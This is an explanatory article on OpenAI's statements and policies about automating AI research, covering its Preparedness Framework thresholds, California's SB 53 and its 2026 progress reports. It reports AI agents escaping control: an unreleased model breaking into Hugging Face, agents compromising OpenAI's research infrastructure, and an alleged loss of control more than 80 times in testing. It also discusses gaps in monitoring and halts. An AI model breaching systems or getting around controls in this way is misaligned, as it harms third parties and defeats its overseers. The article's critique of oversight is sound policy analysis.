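# OpenAI's public statements on automating AI research and on disclosure mandates

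## The April 2025 framework and its promise to track AI self-improvement

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has said publicly that it is building AI systems to do the work of AI researchers. Between April 2025 and December 2026, it set dates for that goal, began publishing figures on its progress, and took positions on what the law should require AI companies to report.

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try. This work produces better AI, which can then take on more of the work. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the name for that loop, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. The software developer Willison (2026) defines it as AI systems helping to train their successors. The term can cover anything from a team whose coding assistant helps it finish the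 next model a week sooner to "full" RSI, in which successive generations are developed without human direction. A system card is the document OpenAI publishes with a model, reporting its safety tests and their results. A disclosure mandate is a legal duty on a company to report specified facts to the public or to a government.

Disclosure matters because outsiders can see little of how OpenAI automates its research. Anyone with an account can test a model once OpenAI releases it, but short of a leak, nobody outside can test a model that runs only on OpenAI's own computers, count the experiments it ran, or tell whether a person or a machine wrote the code for its successor. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) uses the company's own figures to describe how much work AI agents were doing inside OpenAI.

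### A category for self-improvement

OpenAI's standing policy on AI self-improvement is its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards they require. The first version dates from December 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, dated 15 April 2025, made AI self-improvement one of three "Tracked Categories", the capabilities OpenAI undertakes to measure most closely. The other two are biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. A capability qualifies only if it creates a risk of severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk must also be plausible, measurable, beyond what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy.

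Before OpenAI deploys a covered model, its staff run automated tests that stand in for the dangerous capability and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold and recommends what to do. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a study by outside experts. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, with oversight from a board committee. Outside evaluators take part only when OpenAI decides a deployment warrants them.

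The earlier version had a broader category called Model Autonomy, which OpenAI split up in version 2. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category. The ability to carry out long tasks without direction and the ability to survive and replicate independently moved to a lower tier of "Research Categories", for which OpenAI thought its threat models were still too immature. OpenAI said it set self-improvement apart because it requires different tests from the other two abilities and because it presents a distinct risk, a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" whose consequences could be severe and hard to predict. Such an acceleration would be even harder to track for people who rely on what OpenAI publishes than for OpenAI itself.

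### The two thresholds

Each Tracked Category has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches High in self-improvement when its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with their 2024 baseline. OpenAI treats the High threshold as an early warning that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and as the point by which it should have made significant progress on the safety and security work needed at Critical.

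Critical means that a model can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI describes as fully automated AI research and development. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model produces a generational improvement, comparable to the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in one fifth of the calendar time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that this pace holds for several months.

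At High, the only safeguards OpenAI lists for this category are security controls, which protect the model against theft and tampering. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards at High against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developers' intentions) before large-scale internal use. This difference is odd because models speed up research mainly inside the company. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a response whenever a model is High in any category, which partly narrows the difference. At Critical, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, but Version 2 contains no such standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum analysis from April 2025, identified this omission as important.

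A good deal of progress could occur before the lagging indicator is met. OpenAI's example of a sped-up generation takes four weeks, so the 2024 baseline is twenty weeks. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would make as much progress in that time as in 30 months at the 2024 pace, or about six and a half steps the size of o1 to o3. That would put it two years ahead of where the 2024 pace would have. If "several" means three, the total is 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. Both totals exclude progress made while the pace was rising to five times the 2024 rate, and both assume that it rises no further.

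*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, centres on that arithmetic. It estimates that roughly three years' worth of progress would occur before the trigger, somewhat more than the 30 months from the sustained period alone. It also notes that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had used a doubling of pace where OpenAI used a factor of five.

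The critique's three-year figure holds only if the leading indicator has not already been met. Either indicator is enough to trigger the halt, and a superhuman research agent would probably exist for some time before its work produced half a year of shorter development cycles, because experiments still need computing time and models still need training. In that case the halt would come much earlier than the figure suggests. The figure could still hold if a very large population of merely competent agents multiplied the pace by five without any single agent that anyone would call superhuman, because then only the lagging indicator would be met.

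The LessWrong post dismisses the leading indicator because a model that already outperforms the best human researchers comes too late for a warning, and because OpenAI offers no benchmark or method for recognising one. The second objection is more serious. Without a test, OpenAI decides for itself whether the indicator has been met, even though its own criteria for a Tracked Category include measurability.

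The post makes a similar complaint about the lagging indicator, since OpenAI defines neither a "generational" improvement nor a way to compare one release with another. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how fast pre-training algorithms gain efficiency, which has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The post argues that a fivefold acceleration might therefore already fall within the measurement error. That seems too strong for pre-training alone, because the interval spans a factor of about three. The argument is more persuasive for the later stages of training, which have produced much of the recent progress and which researchers measure less well. OpenAI also has its own training records, but outsiders could not check its answer without them.

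The post proposes a limit fixed in advance and judged by an independent body. OpenAI would halt when that body determined that a model's "time horizon" had passed two months. The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs to produce a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, though the post concedes that the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary. To support its call for an independent judge, the post cites the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, where outside groups had tested biological and cyber capabilities but not self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September, again lists only the company's own tests in support of its finding that the model was below High in this category. In November OpenAI brought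 in four outside assessors, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring, none of which covers deciding whether a model has crossed the self-improvement threshold.

### What OpenAI undertook to publish

In Section 5.2 of the framework, OpenAI commits to publishing information about its results "for major deployments". This will include the scope of the testing, the capability evaluations for each Tracked Category, the reasoning behind the decision to deploy, and anything else about the model that was decisive. For a model beyond High, OpenAI will also describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety.

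The framework's promise has some value because OpenAI publishes a verdict on self-improvement each time it launches a major model. The first appeared in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, where OpenAI rated both models below High in all three categories. But OpenAI decides which deployments are major, what to redact and whether a model has crossed a threshold, and readers of the card cannot appeal those decisions.

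The larger gap concerns models that OpenAI uses without releasing. The testing rules cover "significant agents deployed only internally" if these represent a substantial advance in capability, so "major deployments" could be read as including major internal ones. But the announcement that accompanied the framework, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), suggests otherwise, because it promises to publish findings "with each frontier model release".

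If OpenAI gives its researchers a much stronger agent in January and releases nothing comparable until June, it should test the agent in January and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group. Employees may ask for a summary, but the public would learn of the results only in June, or never if the agent stayed in-house. Meanwhile, the agent would already be doing research. Even a complete system card need not include a measure of how much faster OpenAI's research has become, which is what the thresholds describe, because scores on coding and model-training tests would satisfy section 5.2.

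OpenAI has since acknowledged that models can be dangerous before release. In the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI published that account, and an earlier warning about a coming model called Astra, while Astra was still unreleased, although Section 5.2 did not require it to publish either.

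### Reactions and the clause on rivals

OpenAI presented version 2 as a sharper version of the framework. It dropped the old "low" and "medium" levels, which had played no part in decisions, set criteria for what OpenAI would track, and added Safeguards Reports to show whether protections were sufficient. Even the 2026 LessWrong critique says it is good to have thresholds at all.

Much of the early criticism concerned what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI dropped persuasion, a category in the first version, on the grounds that it did not fit the new definition of severe harm and that many of its problems need solutions at the level of society. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced, arguing that the need for some societal response does not relieve OpenAI of its own part. The dispute bears on self-improvement because OpenAI used the same discretion to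 promote that category and remove persuasion in a single revision, and it could later remove self-improvement in the same way.

Critics also objected to section 4.3, which allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer produces a High or Critical system without comparable ones. The LessWrong post calls this an escape hatch. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. The duty to acknowledge adjustments rules out lowering the safeguards quietly, but OpenAI alone judges the overall risk. The clause is also difficult to apply to self-improvement. The framework covers a rival that might "develop or release" such a system, whereas the announcement mentions only release.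 OpenAI could not observe a rival's internal research agent, just as outsiders cannot observe OpenAI's, so it is unclear what rigorous confirmation would involve.

### Whether OpenAI has revised the framework

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached it. OpenAI does not appear to have met this expectation, though it was not a firm pledge.

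On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. Eleven days later, it said that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework and would "evolve" the document. Constantin (2026) reported this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Before the rewrite, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, declared Astra the company's first Critical model under the existing thresholds. Its link to the framework leads to the April 2025 announcement.

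Astra was also the first test of what a halt means in practice, because the framework gives the same instruction for a Critical finding in cybersecurity as for one in self-improvement. OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements and held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), while smaller-scale training continued. It restarted the large run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September. The halt was partial and lasted weeks. OpenAI drew up the stricter requirements during the halt, then judged that its safeguards were sufficient. A Critical finding in self-improvement could be handled the same way, with the added complication that the model might be doing part of the safety work.

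There is also some doubt about who now makes these assessments. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, but it leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version of the Preparedness Framework among its items dated 7 October to 9 November 2026. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training through deployment. OpenAI had said in August that the revised framework would cover the same subject.

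## The August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom and California's SB 53

The Preparedness Framework is voluntary. By April 2025, OpenAI had twice told governments that American states should not decide whether the law should require anything similar.

The first occasion was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most advanced models to write safety protocols, with enforcement by the attorney general and a new state board. OpenAI (2024) opposed it in a letter of 21 August 2024 to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, endorsed the aim of safe development but argued that federal agencies should handle risks such as biological and nuclear weapons. Kwon wrote that states competing for the few available experts would spread them too thin, and that companies might leave California. Kwon would leave narrower subjects,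 such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, to the states. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

OpenAI's second statement was a submission to the White House on 13 March 2025, signed by its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane. Lehane (2025) cited 781 AI bills already before state legislatures that year and proposed that companies work with the federal government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, participating companies would receive liability protections, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models, meaning that federal law would displace those rules. Lehane gave SB 1047 as the example and acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress. Five months later, Lehane asked California to grant much the same relief itself, which would not need an act of Congress.

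### What Lehane asked for

Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047. Lehane did not name SB 53 or object to disclosure as such. Lehane asked for deemed compliance, which means treating a company as meeting one set of rules because it has accepted another. California would "consider frontier model developers compliant with its state requirements" if they signed a parallel framework such as the EU Code of Practice, which makers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or if they entered a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models.

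Lehane was asking for more than the letter's language about harmonising rules suggests. Either signing the EU Code or making a federal agreement would have been enough. He did not mention whether a company had to keep to what it signed, or say what a federal agreement would have to contain. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the EU Code and had committed to testing with CAISI, so it would have complied with California's rules from the first day without doing anything new.

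Lehane first argued that the EU Code already imposed requirements similar to many that California was contemplating, so a second set would add work without adding safety. But the more similar the rules are, the less work the second set adds, because one document can serve for both. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* later did this in about twenty pages. A modest amount of duplication remains, because the two regimes define the covered models differently and OpenAI reviews its model reports every six months only for Europe.

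The argument about expertise is better. Lehane wrote that federal and European bodies could carry out reviews that a state cannot, including tests that need sensitive information and national-security knowledge. Even *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a hostile critique by nomadsvagabonds, agreed that California should not run its own tests against classified biological threats. SB 53 did not propose such tests. An earlier version would have required third-party audits from 2030, but under the bill's core provisions companies would publish safety policies and report serious incidents, and state officials do not need a security clearance to receive those reports.

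Lehane asked California to exempt small firms from rules that larger companies were better able to bear, and warned against "a California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation", referring to a law that Lehane's side blames for making housing hard to build. This is a reason to exempt start-ups but not OpenAI. The company came close to saying so in a web post that accompanied the letter: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot" (OpenAI, 2025). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, attributes that sentence to the letter, but it appears only in the post.

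Lehane's last argument was that Chinese companies would probably ignore state laws and would gain if inconsistent standards slowed their American rivals. How much the rules would slow American companies depends on what compliance costs, and Lehane gave no estimate. The argument is also hard to reconcile with his claim about duplication, because it depends on California's rules conflicting with the European ones he had just called similar.

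### What Californians would have lost

A company could have met the CAISI condition without publishing anything. *The Safe Harbor Trap* describes CAISI agreements as voluntary arrangements for particular tests, with an emphasis on national security. The results may be classified, the agency does not have to publish them, and California cannot enforce the terms.

The EU Code is also voluntary, but it has a binding statute behind it. According to the critique, the Code directs information mainly to regulators and customers, and publication is optional. OpenAI's own document partly fits that description. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public summary of a fuller safety framework for Europe, while for California it is the framework itself. On this point Californians would have lost less than the critique implies, at least from OpenAI, because they can read the same text under state law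 that OpenAI offers as its European summary.

Read literally, Lehane's proposal would have exempted a signatory from every duty in the bill, including reporting incidents to the state, and the attorney general could not have enforced any of the bill against that company. Californians would still have had whatever OpenAI chose to publish, such as its system cards, and the state's general laws on matters like unfair business practices.

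The critique's main charge is that Lehane presented substitution as harmonisation. Harmonisation aligns definitions and cuts duplicate paperwork while each authority keeps its power to enforce, whereas substitution exempts a company from one set of rules if it complies with another. The critique repeatedly misquotes the letter, but the charge holds against the actual wording. The critique also pointed out that the comprehensive federal framework OpenAI wanted states to defer to did not exist, and that OpenAI had not campaigned for a federal law containing SB 53's main protections.

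The best defense of the exchange is that it could have made Californians safer even if it gave them less public information. European regulators can see documents that no company would publish, and federal testers may find a dangerous capability that a company's own assessment missed. If the promise of relief from state rules persuaded a reluctant developer to accept outside testing, California would have gained something it could not produce alone. This argument works for a company that had accepted neither regime, but it does little for OpenAI, which had accepted both. It also does not explain why signing should be enough when California could have required that the other rules be equivalent to its own and that the company follow them.

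### SB 53 as enacted

On 29 August an Assembly committee removed the bill's audit requirement and, according to the critique, raised the threshold for covered developers from $100 million to $500 million. More amendments followed on 5 September. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8 on 13 September, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that Newsom called it a blueprint for other states in his signing statement.

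The statute, which the legal archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
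- publish a report with each new or substantially modified model it deploys, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played (a system card can serve);
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets;
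- report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

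The act does not require companies to disclose how much of their research AI systems carry out. The summaries on internal use come closest, but they only need to address catastrophic risk. The act defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, because a model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The definition does not include faster research, so a developer could report that its agents were unlikely to escape control and omit that they had doubled the pace of its work. The public would not see the summary either, since the act exempts it from California's public records law.

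If OpenAI used an agent internally from January but didn't release it until June, the state might receive a confidential summary by April. The public would still wait until June, because the duty to publish begins only when a company makes a model available to others.

Employees are another possible source of information. The act bars a developer from retaliating against "covered employees" who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. It defines covered employees as staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The engineers who build research agents know best how much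 work the agents do, but they probably fall outside the definition. California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report a violation, but automating research is not a violation.

OpenAI got part of what it asked for. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for incident reporting are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and the state will deem it compliant to the extent that it does. This is much narrower than Lehane's proposal. It covers only incident reporting, the EU Code cannot qualify, and neither, on its face, can a voluntary agreement with CAISI. A company that fails to meet the federal standard also violates the state act, so a state can deem companies compliant and still keep its power to enforce, contrary to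 the critique's assumption.

Under another clause, which may matter more to a company that works with CAISI, the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a testing agreement counts as a contract and forbids disclosing certain results, it could override a duty to publish them. It is unclear whether OpenAI's letter influenced either provision.

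### Lobbying, subpoenas and a super PAC

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, a year before the company called for strengthening it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, writes that the law was weakened after the technology industry lobbied, but does not tie any particular amendment to OpenAI. Lehane gave a different account after the signing, writing on LinkedIn that OpenAI had "worked to improve" the bill. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI tried to narrow a bill it expected to pass.

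Lehane's phrase provoked Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *Artificial intelligence models*, lists Encode as one of the bill's three sources. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, recounts that a sheriff's deputy served Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI during dinner at his home in August 2025. OpenAI issued the subpoena as part of its litigation with Elon Musk and requested all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53. Calvin said that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. He had kept quiet until Newsom signed the bill because he did not want to turn a debate about its merits into a story about Encode and OpenAI.

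Kwon replied that Encode had supported Musk in the case and had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest against the company, and subpoenas are a standard way to find out. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he also denied that Musk was behind SB 53.

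Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk and money, but it explains less well why OpenAI demanded everything Calvin had written privately about a pending bill. OpenAI might have hoped to find that a competitor had helped draft it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described a similarly broad demand, which in practice covered every journalist and congressional office the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that there were many ways to engage productively on something like SB 53. None of this proves that OpenAI intended to intimidate anyone. Encode refused to hand over documents, and Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not responded.

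Campaign money is even weaker evidence of OpenAI's policy. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, backed Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). *The Safe Harbor Trap* puts the pledges from Brockman and others at more than $100 million, describes their purpose as fighting state regulation, and treats the campaign as part of OpenAI's own strategy. But Brockman's donations were personal. They show what one of the company's leaders was willing to fund and do not establish that OpenAI directed the spending.

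### The law in force

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the framework the act requires. That document lists self-improvement as one source of "loss of control", alongside deception and misalignment. It divides loss-of-control risk into tiers according to how well a model performs complex work and evades monitoring. None of the tiers is based on the speed of research, so the document has no equivalent of the Preparedness Framework's fivefold-acceleration test.

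The first public accusation under the act came within weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its system card treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution and below High in self-improvement. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had skipped the misalignment safeguards its own framework required at the High level. SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

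OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The company judged from indirect tests and its own experts' opinions that the model lacked such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. Calvin read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

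The dispute depends on whether OpenAI explained its rule or changed it. If the system card changed the rule, the act required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The act might excuse a misleading statement about compliance if it was made in good faith, but it provides no such defence for failing to follow the framework. OpenAI could perhaps argue that the Preparedness Framework is not its framework under the act, although it did not rely on that argument in the reply that Nolan reports. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there appears to have been no public enforcement action over the release.

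A more serious event that summer, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, fell outside SB 53's reporting rules. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Wiener called the omission a mistake. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the gap. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and property damage generally has to exceed $1 billion. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

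California sued over the attack in November 2026. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

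## The research intern and researcher goals, and OpenAI's progress reports

Neither the Preparedness Framework nor SB 53 requires OpenAI to publicly disclose how much of its research is done by AI systems. Most of what outsiders know comes from two goals the company announced in October 2025 and two reports it published in September and November 2026.

### Two dates

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, presented the goals in a livestream on 28 October 2025. The Information reported that Pachocki set a goal of AI systems that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. Altman repeated both dates the next day in a post, which the online thread *automated research* reproduces. He wrote that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and that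 "a true automated AI researcher" would follow. He added that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal", but that the potential impacts were so great that being open about it was in the public interest.

Altman's post did not say which tasks either system would have to complete, how often it would have to succeed, or who would judge, all of which outsiders would need to know to tell whether OpenAI had met its goals. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the intern more specifically, as a system for tasks that would take a person a few days. The 2028 goal was a system of many agents, which Pachocki described as "a whole research lab in a data center".

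### The September report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, declared the first goal met. OpenAI defined a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It reported "strong progress" toward the 2028 goal, which it now described as a researcher working under human supervision. OpenAI also wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full RSI safely, and that having reasons to automate research did not make rapid RSI desirable.

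The technology site Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set and defined the goal itself, then measured and graded its own result. That is accurate, but OpenAI did not invent the "few days" criterion to fit the result, since it had been public for about six months. A bigger weakness is that OpenAI cited "our measurements" as evidence of success without identifying which ones showed that it had met the goal. The longest tasks for which it gave a result in words would take a person four to eight hours, while the definition includes tasks several times longer.

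The figure that drew the most attention was 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI added up the time its coding agents spent running across the research organisation, divided it into eight-hour days, and compared the total with the working time of its staff. Before June, agents had run for less time than people worked, but by mid-August they were running for about 25 hours for every eight hours of human work. Jungco (2026) warned in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that the number may sound like three additional researchers for each human one.

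OpenAI's measure counts how long agents run, so it can overstate or understate how much they contribute to research. Suppose a researcher's training run keeps crashing, and she sets four agents on the problem for six hours each. Three follow false leads, and the fourth finds a mistyped setting that a colleague who knew the code would have spotted in half an hour. The measure would record three agent-workdays for half an hour of skilled work. Conversely, an agent that writes a day's worth of code in ten minutes would add only about a fiftieth of a workday, and if OpenAI made its models run twice as fast, the measure would fall by half for the same output. Running agents in parallel also makes it easy to accumulate hours. In *How agents are transforming work*, OpenAI reported that its heaviest users, at the 99th percentile, regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day.

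By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI calculated these amounts using the prices it charges outside customers, not its own costs. It counted everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and its data covered most, but not all, agent use.

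The success rates come closer to measuring research. OpenAI used an AI agent to review records of work that researchers had delegated between January and July, sort the tasks by how long a person would need to do them, and judge whether each had succeeded. Success rates generally rose over the period. But over the last six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A short correction and an afternoon of steering both count as interventions, so the figure shows how often agents needed help but not how much. OpenAI also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably include a disproportionate share of open-ended research, where success is harder to define. It gave no error rate for the agent's judgments.

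The report's less formal evidence was in some ways more persuasive. Several teams held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments, but attendance declined during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal help channels, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had picked up the traffic. This suggests that agents were answering questions that colleagues used to answer. But high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what agents produced.

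### Where the computing power went

OpenAI also disclosed how its safety restrictions had affected research that summer. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. Reinforcement learning on its newest models paused for two weeks. On 7 August, the day it warned about Astra's cyber capabilities, OpenAI confined that model to more secure environments.

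The following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to others rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease. These figures imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of total computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI considered the pattern consistent with researchers moving their experiments to other models, and had heard anecdotally that they were doing so.

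The figures cover only one week of the reinforcement-learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, but they show that restricting one model can leave the overall amount of research almost unchanged. In the framework, OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical threshold for self-improvement. If the halt applied to only one model, OpenAI could use the freed computing power to build another.

### How an intern could be "below High"

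OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three days before declaring the intern goal met, and in the system card it rated the model below High in self-improvement. The main evidence was a test built from 41 real bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them (78.05%). OpenAI wrote that this was below its "indicative threshold" for High but did not state that threshold in the card's text, although it stated the thresholds for the biology tests there. One more solved bug would have raised the score to 80.5%, so Astra could have missed the threshold by as few as one bug or as many as nine.

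The other tests were narrower. In one, the model had to write faster low-level code for OpenAI's own chips. In another, it had to speed up the training of a small language model on a single GPU. Astra beat its predecessor at this, but OpenAI cautioned that the task did not show that the model could design and run training at the largest scale. In a third test, the model had five hours to improve an existing open-source model, and in a fourth, it had to solve 72 machine-learning competition problems. OpenAI described all its capability tests as lower bounds on the model's ability, since better prompting or longer runs might improve the results.

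As worded, the two September claims are compatible. An intern carries out well-defined tasks under direction. High requires an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A system could easily meet the first standard and miss the second. A mid-career engineer would not need help with more than half of the day-long tasks they completed.

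But OpenAI never put the two standards on a common scale. The debugging test fits the definition of an intern almost exactly, because the tasks are well defined and some took skilled people days. The same 32 solved bugs could support both the announcement that the intern had arrived and the finding that the model was below High. The standards also require different evidence. High concerns the effect on OpenAI's researchers, but the card's self-improvement section relied on test scores. The information on how those researchers worked appeared in the progress report, which could not provide the 2024 comparison in full because OpenAI began tracking experiments per researcher only in January 2025.

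The two standards turned out to be close together. OpenAI had rated all its GPT-5.6 models, and then GPT-6 Astra, below High. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated that model High, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than eleven weeks earlier. The companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, stayed below High. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on the tests behind the High rating.

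### The November report

OpenAI published the second progress report a day later, on 18 November. It has the same main title as the first, *Research acceleration* (2026), with the subtitle "The jagged frontier", a common term for AI's uneven abilities. It covers inputs first, such as agent use and how researchers spend their time, then the research process, then outputs.

OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks in October without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. This measure is stricter than the success rate in the September report, which included tasks where people had helped. Performance varied with the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded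 at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks in inference coding, writing the software that serves a finished model to its users.

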